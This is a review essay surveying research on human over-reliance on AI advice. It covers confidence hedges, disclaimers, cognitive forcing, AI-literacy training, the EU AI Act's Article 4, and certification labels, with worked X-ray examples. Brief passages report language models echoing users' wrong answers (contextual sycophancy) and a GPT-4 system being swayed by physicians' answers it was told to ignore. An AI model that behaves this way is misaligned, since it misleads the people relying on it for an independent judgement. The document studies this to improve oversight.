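A confidence display helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this by adding hedges to an AI partner's contributions. In one condition, where only the wrong contributions were hedged, and all of them were, people's acceptance of wrong contributions fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right ones fell only from 79% to 74%.

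In the other condition, the AI placed hedges based on its own uncertainty, hedging 29 wrong contributions and 13 right ones. Acceptance fell by 16 percentage points on the wrong contributions it hedged and by 18 points on right contributions overall. Neither change was statistically significant, but the results gave no sign that these hedges helped people tell right contributions from wrong ones. People evidently respond well to accurate warnings, so the difficulty is getting an AI to produce them.

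A language model's usual wording is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge, so a user who rejected every hedged answer would still accept three-quarters of the errors. Hedges did carry some information, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. But wording scored only 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

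Stated probabilities also had mixed results for the medical students in the previous section.

### Warnings and disclaimers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two other designs in a preregistered experiment with 400 participants. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the US law-school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that half of it was wrong. The disclaimer was the same every time and began "Remember to verify this information". A second design highlighted words the model had given a low probability. A third gave the reasoning but left out the answer, so participants had to work it out.

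The table covers cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer.

| Form of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% |

The disclaimer was the only design that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed. The other two made people reject more wrong advice. They also seemed to make people reject more right advice, but this effect was not statistically significant.

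This matters more when the AI is reliable. Participants' first answers were right only 36% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people kept their first answer whenever they rejected its advice, then at the rates in the table, highlighting would lower their accuracy by about 7 percentage points and the disclaimer would raise it by about 3.

This evidence doesn't show that a one-line warning solves over-reliance. The result comes from two questions, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the same ratio in a second task, which was to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues also expect people to start ignoring a warning that is always shown. Telling students in Skitka's simulated flights to verify every instruction made no significant difference.

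### Should the AI or the person go first?

All of Bo's participants answered before seeing the advice, and answering first may itself reduce over-reliance. Xu and colleagues tested this by varying the order. Some participants judged each image without help and then saw the AI's suggestion. Others saw the suggestion immediately, then reconsidered with it hidden.

Seeing the AI first appeared to increase deference. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher among members of the public who saw the AI first, although the difference was not significant after adjusting for other factors. Among physicians who saw explanations from a language model, the share was 19 points higher.

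However, the measure does not separate deference from lack of skill. The AI was wrong on two or three of each physician's 12 cases. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would miss all of those cases about three times in four, and so would usually count as deferential. This problem affects both orders, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it makes the size of the difference hard to interpret. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders.

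A randomized trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026 found, if anything, an advantage in seeing the AI first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*) asked 70 US physicians to diagnose written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other first answered using conventional resources such as medical databases, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

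| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI after the physician | 82% |
| AI before the physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to patients, physicians who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

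These findings are compatible because the AI scored higher than physicians working without it, so deferring to it more would tend to raise their average score even if they also accepted more of its errors. Everett and colleagues did not report results separately for right and wrong advice, so we cannot tell from the trial whether this happened. We know only that when physicians answered first, seeing the AI's analysis lowered their score on diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases and raised it in 36%.

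The AI was also less independent when it went second, because physicians pasted their own answers into the system. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% of the time when it went first. The system was told to ignore the physician's answers, but they evidently still influenced it. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should have the AI analyze the case before it receives the physician's answer, and show the result only after the physician has committed to an answer.

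### Cognitive forcing

Asking people to answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements so that people think a decision through. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, sometimes with a statement of its confidence. Including that statement made no significant difference. Of the three forcing designs, one made people commit to an answer before seeing the suggestion, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one made them click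 a button to see it.

| Identifying the ingredient | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Overall accuracy | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance considerably, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made people less accurate when the AI was right. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same effects would have lowered overall accuracy by about 3 points.

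Later tests have also had mixed results. Bo and colleagues used a form of forcing when they left out the answer. People rejected more wrong advice but did not clearly get better at telling right advice from wrong. In the bean-counting task, some participants seem to have ignored the advice because finishing the calculation took too much effort. Forcing is therefore most useful where wrong outputs are common or especially harmful. For example, a hospital might require radiologists to record their own reading first only for types of image on which its tool often fails.

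### The cost in satisfaction and adoption

Users tend to rate cognitive forcing designs lower, though the evidence is weaker than researchers often suggest. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, describes the 2021 results as showing that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Participants in the 2021 study did rate the forcing designs as significantly more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but their average trust and desire to use the system frequently were only slightly lower, and those differences were not significant. The stronger evidence is a correlation. People who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI was wrong.

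Bo's participants rated advice less helpful in all three altered designs, including the disclaimer, which had improved their decisions on the logic questions. A company that chose a design by user ratings would have picked the plain version, where people followed wrong advice most often.

Users don't always dislike having to answer before they see the AI's answer. In Everett's trial, 98% of the physicians who had to answer first enjoyed working with the AI, as did 96% of those who saw the AI first. But these physicians had volunteered for a study of AI, and busy staff who must write down an answer for every case might be less patient.

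Adoption figures make these designs look worse even if users like them. Suppose the hospital's tool makes 100 wrong readings per 1,000 X-rays, and radiologists accept 40 of them instead of 60 when they record their own reading first. If they accept as many right readings as before, the overall acceptance rate falls by 2 percentage points. A manager who measures success by acceptance rate would count this as a loss, although the only change is that radiologists catch 20 more errors.

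## Does training make users better judges of AI output?

Cognitive forcing makes people stop and think even if they don't know what to look for. Training is supposed to teach them that. Courses in AI literacy, the knowledge and skills needed to use AI sensibly, may teach people how to use a tool, explain how AI works and fails, and give them practice in catching its errors, with feedback. Many courses combine these three, but the evidence for each is quite different.

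### Physicians with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional medical resources. Half saw error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

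| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The main result, a loss of 14 points, is the difference in reasoning scores after adjustment with a statistical model. The unadjusted difference between the two groups' averages is 11.6 points.

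Both figures are averages over all six cases, but only three came with wrong advice. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, physicians scored about 62% on the cases with wrong advice, 23 points below the group given error-free advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the drop was presumably larger among those who saw the errors.

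The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but it had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training had an effect. Without the course, the physicians might have lost 30 points or 10. Two related trials, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* with 60 participants and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* with 72, also enrolled only physicians with AI training, so they don't provide that comparison either.

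Qazi's trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the difference may come from physicians missing out on correct advice rather than being misled by wrong advice. In Everett's trial, seeing GPT-4's analysis raised physicians' scores by 7 to 10 points. If correct advice raised the scores of Qazi's physicians by 10 points, wrong advice would have lowered their scores on the affected cases by about 13 points compared with working alone.

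Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected in a reply that the result reflects the effect of wrong information in general, not automation bias. Physicians might have done just as badly if the same errors had appeared in a referral letter. Researchers would need another group that received the errors from a human source to test this. Cecil's hiring experiments support the objection, because the supposed source of the advice made little difference in them. Another limitation is that Qazi and colleagues scored the physicians' answers, which don't measure how carefully the physicians checked the advice.

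The harm to the patient is the same whatever the cause, but the objection matters for training. If physicians tend to believe plausible errors from any source, a course about language models addresses only part of the problem, and practice in verifying diagnoses might help more.

### Learning to use the tool

Training in prompting can improve an AI's output without making users better judges of it. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) examined the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. When users' mistakes carried over into the AI's responses, its feedback and the users' final performance both got worse. Teaching people about AI and prompting reduced how often the AI directly repeated their wrong rankings, which improved its advice, but their mistakes still carried over into its responses.

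Better advice is a benefit, and it may be easier to achieve than getting users to catch more errors. But the remaining errors could be especially hard to catch, because an AI that repeats a user's mistake seems to confirm it. The trivia teams had this problem when an AI teammate repeated their wrong answer.

Training does not necessarily make people use AI less. In *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), students' AI literacy predicted how they relied on language models, but not how much. Motivation was the main predictor of the amount. Employers therefore can't assume that trained staff will limit their use to what they can check.

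### Learning how AI works and fails

General lessons about AI's weaknesses can make people more suspicious of its output without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school students to read either a short introduction to ChatGPT or a version that also explained how it works, gave advice on using it and showed screenshots of its mistakes. Each student then saw ChatGPT's solutions to eight math puzzles, half of them wrong, and decided whether to use each one.

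| | Introduction only | With AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 81% | 63% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 56% | 49% |

Only the drop in correct solutions accepted was statistically significant. If ChatGPT had been right 90% of the time and students had behaved the same way, those with the longer text would have rejected about 160 more correct solutions per 1,000 and caught about seven more wrong ones.

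The study is small, and the longer text took only about four minutes to read, so it is weak evidence about longer courses. It does show how training can look successful on the wrong measure. Students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, and they accepted fewer solutions overall. An organisation worried about over-reliance might have welcomed both results.

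Many students also missed errors that required no knowledge of AI to detect. In one puzzle about weighing five objects, ChatGPT's calculation gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted its answer. Students who took longer over wrong solutions accepted fewer of them (a correlation of -0.41), but those who took longer over right solutions also rejected more of them (0.35). We would expect this pattern if students were becoming doubtful without finding errors.

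Peters and Scharlau got a similar result when they urged people to be sceptical. Participants classified images with advice from an AI, and the researchers deliberately made the advice worse during the experiment. According to TRR 318, the German research centre that hosted the project, calls for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to reduce it.

Other short lessons have done better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a brief text warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data significantly reduced over-reliance. They also cite Morrill and Noetel, who found that five minutes of reading reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Chiang and Yin's text told people something about when the AI would fail, which is more useful for deciding what to reject than knowing that it sometimes fails.

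Lessons can also influence which questions people ask an AI. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Both made people less willing to ask it high-risk health questions but had no effect on their willingness to ask low-risk ones. This is a kind of discrimination, but the study measured intentions rather than behavior, and avoiding a risky question is easier than judging the answer to it.

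### Practising on the system's failures

Letting people experience a system's failure has more effect than telling them it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had people supervise a simulated process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely.

The benefit of training depends on the kind of failure. A second experiment, reported by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some of the 24 participants experienced missed alarms during training, and the others were only told that failures might occur. Experiencing missed alarms made participants monitor for them more carefully and reduced their omission errors. It did not affect how carefully they checked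 the aid's diagnoses or how often they followed wrong ones.

The experiment had so few participants that it could have failed to detect a modest effect on diagnoses. But the result for omission errors is valuable, because Skitka's warnings did not reduce them. This result suggests that the hospital should train radiologists both on X-rays where the tool missed a tumour and on X-rays where it marked a harmless shadow. Practice on false marks alone might not reduce missed tumours.

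In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is compatible with Bahner's results if "prevented" means eliminated. A hospital would still gain from a course that halved the number of missed errors.

The most encouraging evidence on language models comes from *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), which compared 76 students at a French middle school who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. Students in the workshop learned how language models work and fail, and practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, trying it, judging the answer and revising the prompt if necessary. Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested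 prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Good prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Poor prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Follow-up questions after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |

Unlike Puppart and Aru's text, the workshop made students reject mostly poor prompts, although the difference between its effects on good and poor prompts was not statistically significant. Attendees also became better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were right, and scored modestly higher on the problems. The practice tasks came from other subjects, so some of the skill carried over.

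However, the school assigned whole classes according to their timetables, and 27 students who attended the workshop missed the test. The two groups may therefore have differed from the start. Clerc and colleagues tested students only once, so they could not measure how long the benefit lasted. They also could not separate the effect of practice from that of the explanations.

Feedback helps people learn only if it shows where the AI was wrong. Immediate feedback, combined with payment, helped Shaw and Nave's participants, but it did little for Vinas's physicians, who rarely saw a case that could expose the AI's mistake. Hospital work is closer to the conditions in Vinas's study. A radiologist who wrongly clears an X-ray may not find out for months, if ever, so a training course may be one of the few places to get clear feedback.

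Training in the task itself may help more than training in AI. In both the skin-condition and the mammogram experiments, people with more clinical training or experience were better at resisting wrong suggestions. The people compared also differed in ways other than training, but it makes sense that someone who reads X-rays well would be more likely to notice the tool's mistakes.

### Does AI literacy go with overconfidence?

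Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people answer 20 law-school admission questions with help from GPT-4o. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. Those who claimed more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores more (a correlation of 0.21).

This correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The other two parts of the literacy questionnaire, on judging AI critically and applying it in practice, did not correlate significantly with overestimation. Because participants rated their own literacy, people who tend to overrate themselves would score high on both literacy and overestimation even if knowing about AI had no effect on confidence.

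A more useful result for designers of training is that all three parts of self-rated AI literacy predicted higher average confidence, but none predicted how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

AI did not clearly make overestimation worse. In a second study, which rewarded accurate self-assessment, people who used AI overestimated their scores by 3.8 points, and a group without AI overestimated theirs by 3.9. Performance and confidence were both higher with AI, by about the same amount.

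More recent studies give little reason to think training itself causes overconfidence. Puppart and Aru's students were about equally confident in their answers whichever text they had read. In Clerc's study, students' ratings of their own attitudes and knowledge did not reliably predict how they behaved or scored. Self-rated AI literacy therefore seems to be a poor measure of the ability to judge AI output, so employers should not use it to decide who may work with less supervision.

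### How training can widen the gap

A course can make staff better at catching AI errors and still lead them to accept more errors in total, because it also makes them use AI more. Suppose the tool misreads 10% of X-rays. Before a course, the hospital's radiologists use it on 500 of every 1,000 X-rays and catch 60% of its errors, so they accept 20 wrong readings. After the course, they use it on all 1,000 and catch 70% of its errors, so they accept 30.

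That is no reason to cancel the course. The radiologists in the example are more accurate with the tool than without it, so patients benefit from the extra use. The danger is that staff who feel fluent with a tool will also use it for tasks where it is less reliable. If the tool is right on only half of children's X-rays, and the other rates in the example stay the same, radiologists would correctly diagnose 62.5% of them without the tool and the same share with it at a catch rate of 70%. If the catch rate then fell back to 60%, their accuracy with the tool would drop to 60%, lower than without it.

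Using a tool every day maintains the habit of using it but not the skill of spotting its errors, especially if they are rare and nobody points them out. People's own ability at the task may decline too. MIT Media Lab, discussing a study of how people detect misinformation, warns that AI tools that mainly provide quick answers may improve short-term performance while weakening people's own abilities. A radiologist who is out of practice at reading X-rays would catch fewer errors and be less likely to find the right diagnosis after catching one.

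Training can also become outdated when models change. Staff trained on GPT-4o's mistakes learn to look for errors such as impossible weights, which the leading models of late 2026 probably make much less often. None of the experiments above retested people after the model changed. But in Bahner's second experiment, practice with one kind of failure did not protect people against another kind in the same system, so training on an old model's errors probably won't prepare people for the errors of a new one.

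### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

The EU has required organisations to act on AI literacy since February 2025, but it weakened the requirement in 2026. According to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), Article 4 of the AI Act originally required providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The Digital Omnibus, enacted as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed this on 27 July. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account people's knowledge and experience and the context in which they use AI, but they do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

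Legislators explained in the regulation's preamble that a strict duty to ensure sufficient literacy did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller companies. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Commission had wanted to remove the direct duty altogether, but the European Parliament refused.

The change is defensible. Nobody has defined how well people must judge AI output to have a sufficient level of AI literacy, so the old wording could have led companies to buy certificates that proved little. But the new wording gives companies even less reason to find out whether their courses work.

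In its guidance *AI literacy*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, recommends that organisations record the type, content and duration of each AI literacy measure and who took part, and regularly evaluate whether the measures met their objectives. The agency notes that the EU AI Act requires no standardised training or certification, but warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, particularly if harm results.

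A completion rate, the share of staff who have finished a course, measures only participation. Among Qazi's physicians it was 100%. An organisation can use the rate to show that it has done something to comply with Article 4 and to identify departments that have had no training, but the rate doesn't measure how many wrong outputs people accept.

The hospital could find out more with a short exercise. Students in Puppart and Aru's study took an average of 24 minutes to read a text and judge eight solutions. The hospital could give radiologists a similar exercise before a course, just after it and six months later, using recent readings from its own tool. The exercise would have to include correct readings as well as wrong ones, because otherwise a course that teaches people to reject everything would get a perfect score.

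## How do certificates and labels change users' trust?

Most people who use an AI system will never take a course on it or read an audit report, but they may see a label showing that it passed an audit. In some experiments labels raise trust, and in others they have almost no effect. Very few of these experiments can show whether the extra trust is deserved.

### Experiments in which labels raised trust

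Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 Swiss adults who matched the census by age and gender. They used the Digital Trust Label, which digital services can earn by passing an outside audit. Each survey respondent chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis, and rated both from 0 to 100. Respondents then read about the label and rated the same two systems again as if the systems had earned it.

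| | Without label | With label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes: trust | 49.4 | 58.5 | +9.1 |
| High stakes: willingness to use | 52.9 | 61.3 | +8.4 |
| Low stakes: trust | 66.7 | 73.3 | +6.6 |
| Low stakes: willingness to use | 71.5 | 76.1 | +4.6 |

In Scharowski and colleagues' study, the label closed 18% of the gap to a perfect trust score in the high-stakes cases and 20% in the low-stakes ones. The researchers conclude that labels have a larger effect when the stakes are high, but trust in the low-stakes systems started higher, so it had less room to rise.

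The survey also had no group that rated the systems twice without a label. Respondents could easily guess that the researchers expected higher ratings the second time, which may account for some of the increase. The foundation behind the label partly funded the survey but had no role in its design or analysis.

In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of repeated ratings by showing a label to only some participants. For the first two experiments, they recruited people mainly through social media and described a fictional AI that screens job applications. The third used a representative sample of UK adults and added low-stakes systems, such as a music recommender. Participants rated each system on scales from 1 to 7.

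| Experiment | Participants | Label | Effect on trust in the AI's competence | Effect on intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Simple | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232 | Simple | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| 2 | 232 | With list of EU principles | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846 | With list of EU principles | +0.79 | +0.64 |

The effects vary a lot. The simple label raised trust twice as much in the second experiment as in the first, although the scenario and recruitment method were the same. The third experiment is the best guide because its sample was the largest and most representative, but even its figures may be too high for ordinary use because the researchers told the comparison group that the AI had not received a certification label. Real products rarely carry such a notice, and some participants may have taken it as a bad sign.

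In the third experiment, the label's effect was about the same whether the stakes were high or low. This is further reason to doubt that labels work better when the stakes are high.

Labels may also lower trust in unlabelled products. In the third experiment, participants who had seen a label on another system rated the competence of an unlabelled AI 0.30 points lower than those who had seen no labels, and they were less willing to use it. A labelling scheme may therefore partly move trust from unlabelled products to labelled ones. This helps users if the unlabelled products are worse, but not if a good product has not yet been audited.

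### Experiments in which labels made little difference

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals on AI systems generally did not affect trust. They increased trust in the AI only among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This makes sense, because a seal's credibility depends on its issuer's. But people who trust institutions may also be more inclined to trust AI, with or without a seal.

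Whether a label has any effect could depend on who issues it. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award labels, 49% of respondents named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company.

In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. One group had an AI adviser and no information about its quality. A second learned that a reliable agency had certified the AI's processes as unbiased. A third learned of a mathematical proof that the AI would take their preferences into account, which could mean never offering a cautious client a risky portfolio. The last group had a certified human adviser.

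Tausch and colleagues found that the type of assurance had almost no effect on trust or on how much money people invested. The median investment was 30% higher with the mathematically verified adviser, but they present this only as a descriptive difference. Their abstract also contains an error, listing median investments of €65,000 and €50,000 out of a total of €10,000.

Participants' trust then changed substantially when they learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed. A single result is weak evidence about an adviser, because good advice can lose money, but it evidently affected trust more than a certificate or a proof did.

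Seals also failed to raise trust when researchers combined them with explanations. *Explained or Certified?*, a summary of the experiment by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that 436 people used an AI that recommended breakfasts. Each person saw a seal, explanations, both or neither. Trust averaged 3.86 with the seal alone and 3.89 with neither. Explanations raised people's scores on a test of how the AI worked by 0.62 points out of 11, but did not significantly raise trust, even when combined with the seal. The seal was new, and a poor breakfast recommendation does little harm, so a well-known seal on a medical tool might have more effect.

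It is not clear why the experiments disagree. According to Tausch and colleagues, Wischnewski's team explained its result with a "trust tipping point", above which a label does not raise trust further because people already trust the system enough. The Swiss survey counts against this, since the label also raised trust in low-stakes systems that people already trusted fairly well.

How much people learn about a label may matter more. The Swiss respondents and de Almeida's participants read an explanation of the label before they rated the labelled AI. In de Almeida's second experiment, adding the list of principles raised trust by about another half point. But Tausch's participants also knew what the certificate was for, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

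### Does trust follow the grade on a label?

A label that a product either has or lacks is a poor warning. As Scharowski and colleagues point out, users cannot tell whether an unlabeled product failed an audit or was never audited. A graded label, such as the Nutri-Score on European food, can show bad results as well as good ones.

Users' trust does seem to depend on a product's grade. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people hypothetical smart fridges and voice assistants with a low, middle or high grade for data security and privacy. People trusted products with higher grades more and felt less anxious about them.

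*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), a preregistered study with 100 participants, tested a traffic-light label that summarized seven EU criteria for trustworthy AI. Trust, acceptance, intention to use and willingness to pay all rose with the grade. Advertising slogans beside the products made no difference, so participants were not simply responding to any favorable message.

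The researcher assigned the grades at random to invented products, so the studies show that people understand and respond to graded labels, but not that the labels would lead people to better products. Participants who rated their own AI literacy higher reacted more strongly, trusting products with a green light more and those with a red light less. Whether that stronger reaction would help or harm them depends on whether the grades are accurate.

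In both studies, people trusted products without a label about as much as products with the middle grade. Pfeuffer calls this a bias. That level of trust would be reasonable if unlabelled products were average, but under a voluntary scheme they probably would not be, because a company whose product earned a red light could leave the label off. Customers would then trust the product about as much as if it had earned a yellow light. This supports Pfeuffer's argument that graded labels should be compulsory.

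In the 2025 study, text labels also produced more trust than graphics that conveyed the same grades, and Pfeuffer describes text as better suited to increasing trust. But if two labels convey the same information and produce different levels of trust, at least one of those levels must be too high or too low. A designer would need to know how good the products are to choose between the labels.

### What people think a label covers

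A label certifies particular properties, but users may think it covers more. The Digital Trust Label has 35 criteria in four groups: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed people who thought the label addressed their concerns about data well. Some objected that it gave no information about the AI's performance, and one wanted to know whether an AI was right 99% of the time or only 80%. Some also worried that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust". In the researchers' survey, only 55% of respondents agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

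The names of the criteria can also mislead. One of the label's reliability requirements is that the provider protects the continuity of the service. The hospital's X-ray tool could meet that requirement by never going offline and still misread one image in five. Of the 12 interviewees, 11 indicated that the definition of security covered what they had in mind, compared with eight for reliability and only two for fair user interaction.

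Some evidence suggests that a label for one property raises trust in a product's other properties. Pfeuffer's 2025 labels graded only data security and privacy, but people's general trust in the products rose with the grade. Some increase is reasonable, because good privacy is part of what makes a product trustworthy. The study did not measure whether people also expected a fridge with a high privacy grade to order the right groceries.

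In De Almeida's experiments, participants rated the job-screening AI as more competent when it carried the simple label, although that label listed no criteria. They may have assumed that a "trustworthy" AI must also be good at its job.

In Pfeuffer's 2026 study, however, trust did not spread from products to brands, since a product's grade did not affect how people rated its brand. Participants saw each brand with its label only once, so repeated exposure might have had more effect.

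To test directly whether a privacy label makes people think an AI is more accurate, researchers could ask them to estimate how often it is right, with and without the label. Suppose radiologists estimate that an X-ray tool is right 85% of the time without the label and 90% with it. They would be treating care with data as evidence of accurate diagnosis. A company that is careful with data may also be careful about accuracy, but the higher estimate is justified only if tools with good privacy are in fact about five percentage points more accurate.

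### How to test whether labels improve reliance

None of the experiments above varied how well the AI worked, and most asked people to rate imaginary systems. They therefore cannot show whether a label that raises trust by nine points out of 100 corrects an underestimate of the system or worsens an overestimate.

An experiment to test how labels change users' trust would include good and bad systems and show each with a label to some users and without one to others. Users would have to accept or reject individual outputs, so that researchers could count how many correct and incorrect outputs they accepted.

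Suppose the hospital tests two X-ray tools this way. One is the tool from the earlier example, which is right 90% of the time, and the other is a poor tool that is right 60% of the time. For both tools, the label raises acceptance of right and wrong readings by 20 percentage points, as the certificate did in that example, and the other rates are the same as before.

| Per 1,000 X-rays | Good tool, no label | Good tool, label | Poor tool, no label | Poor tool, label |
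|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right readings accepted | 540 | 720 | 360 | 480 |
| Wrong readings accepted | 40 | 60 | 160 | 240 |
| Correct final diagnoses | 840 | 875 | 660 | 650 |

A survey might show the same rise in trust for both tools, but the label leads to 35 more correct diagnoses with the good tool and 10 fewer with the poor one. Whether labelling helps overall would depend on how often certifiers give the label to poor tools.

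The experiment should also measure how carefully users check, because the table assumes that the label does not make radiologists less attentive.

*Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. The researchers varied both whether the AI had a certificate and how reliable it was. Before using it, people trusted a certified AI more than an uncertified one (3.53 compared with 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 compared with 3.87).

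After people had used the AI, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either measure, and the AI's reliability mattered most. Having a certificate also made an unreliable AI fall further short of people's expectations, which reduced their trust. This is reassuring where users soon find out how good a system is, but a certificate could influence people for much longer where feedback is slow, as it is for radiologists.

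The certificate also led users of the unreliable AI to follow its correct advice more often, which the summary describes as more appropriate reliance. But we would expect the same result if the certificate made people more willing to follow any advice. The summary gives no figures for how often they followed wrong advice, where a certificate on an unreliable system could do the most harm.

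## How much does a certificate say about reliability?

A certificate justifies more trust only to the extent that good systems receive it more often than bad ones. Suppose 1,000 AI systems apply for a certificate and 700 are sound, meaning accurate enough for their intended use. The auditor passes 90% of the sound systems and 60% of the unsound ones.

| Per 1,000 systems | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
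| Sound | 630 | 70 |
| Unsound | 180 | 120 |
| Share that are sound | 78% | 37% |

Before seeing the audit result, a buyer should be 70% confident that any one of these systems is sound. A certificate should raise this to about 78%, because 630 of the 810 certified systems are sound. The certificate does not justify any more confidence than that. A buyer who becomes 90% confident is treating the auditor as if it passed only 23% of unsound systems.

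The gain in reliability is smaller still. If sound X-ray tools are right 90% of the time and unsound ones 60%, the average applicant is right 81% of the time and the average certified tool 83%. A radiologist who assumed that every certified tool was right 90% of the time would overestimate their average accuracy by about seven percentage points.

By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is sound by the ratio of the pass rate for sound systems to the pass rate for unsound ones. That ratio is 1.5 in this example. If an auditor passed 90% of both groups, the ratio would be 1 and the certificate would give no information about whether a system is sound, however thorough the audit looked.

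### Weak applicants may want a certificate most

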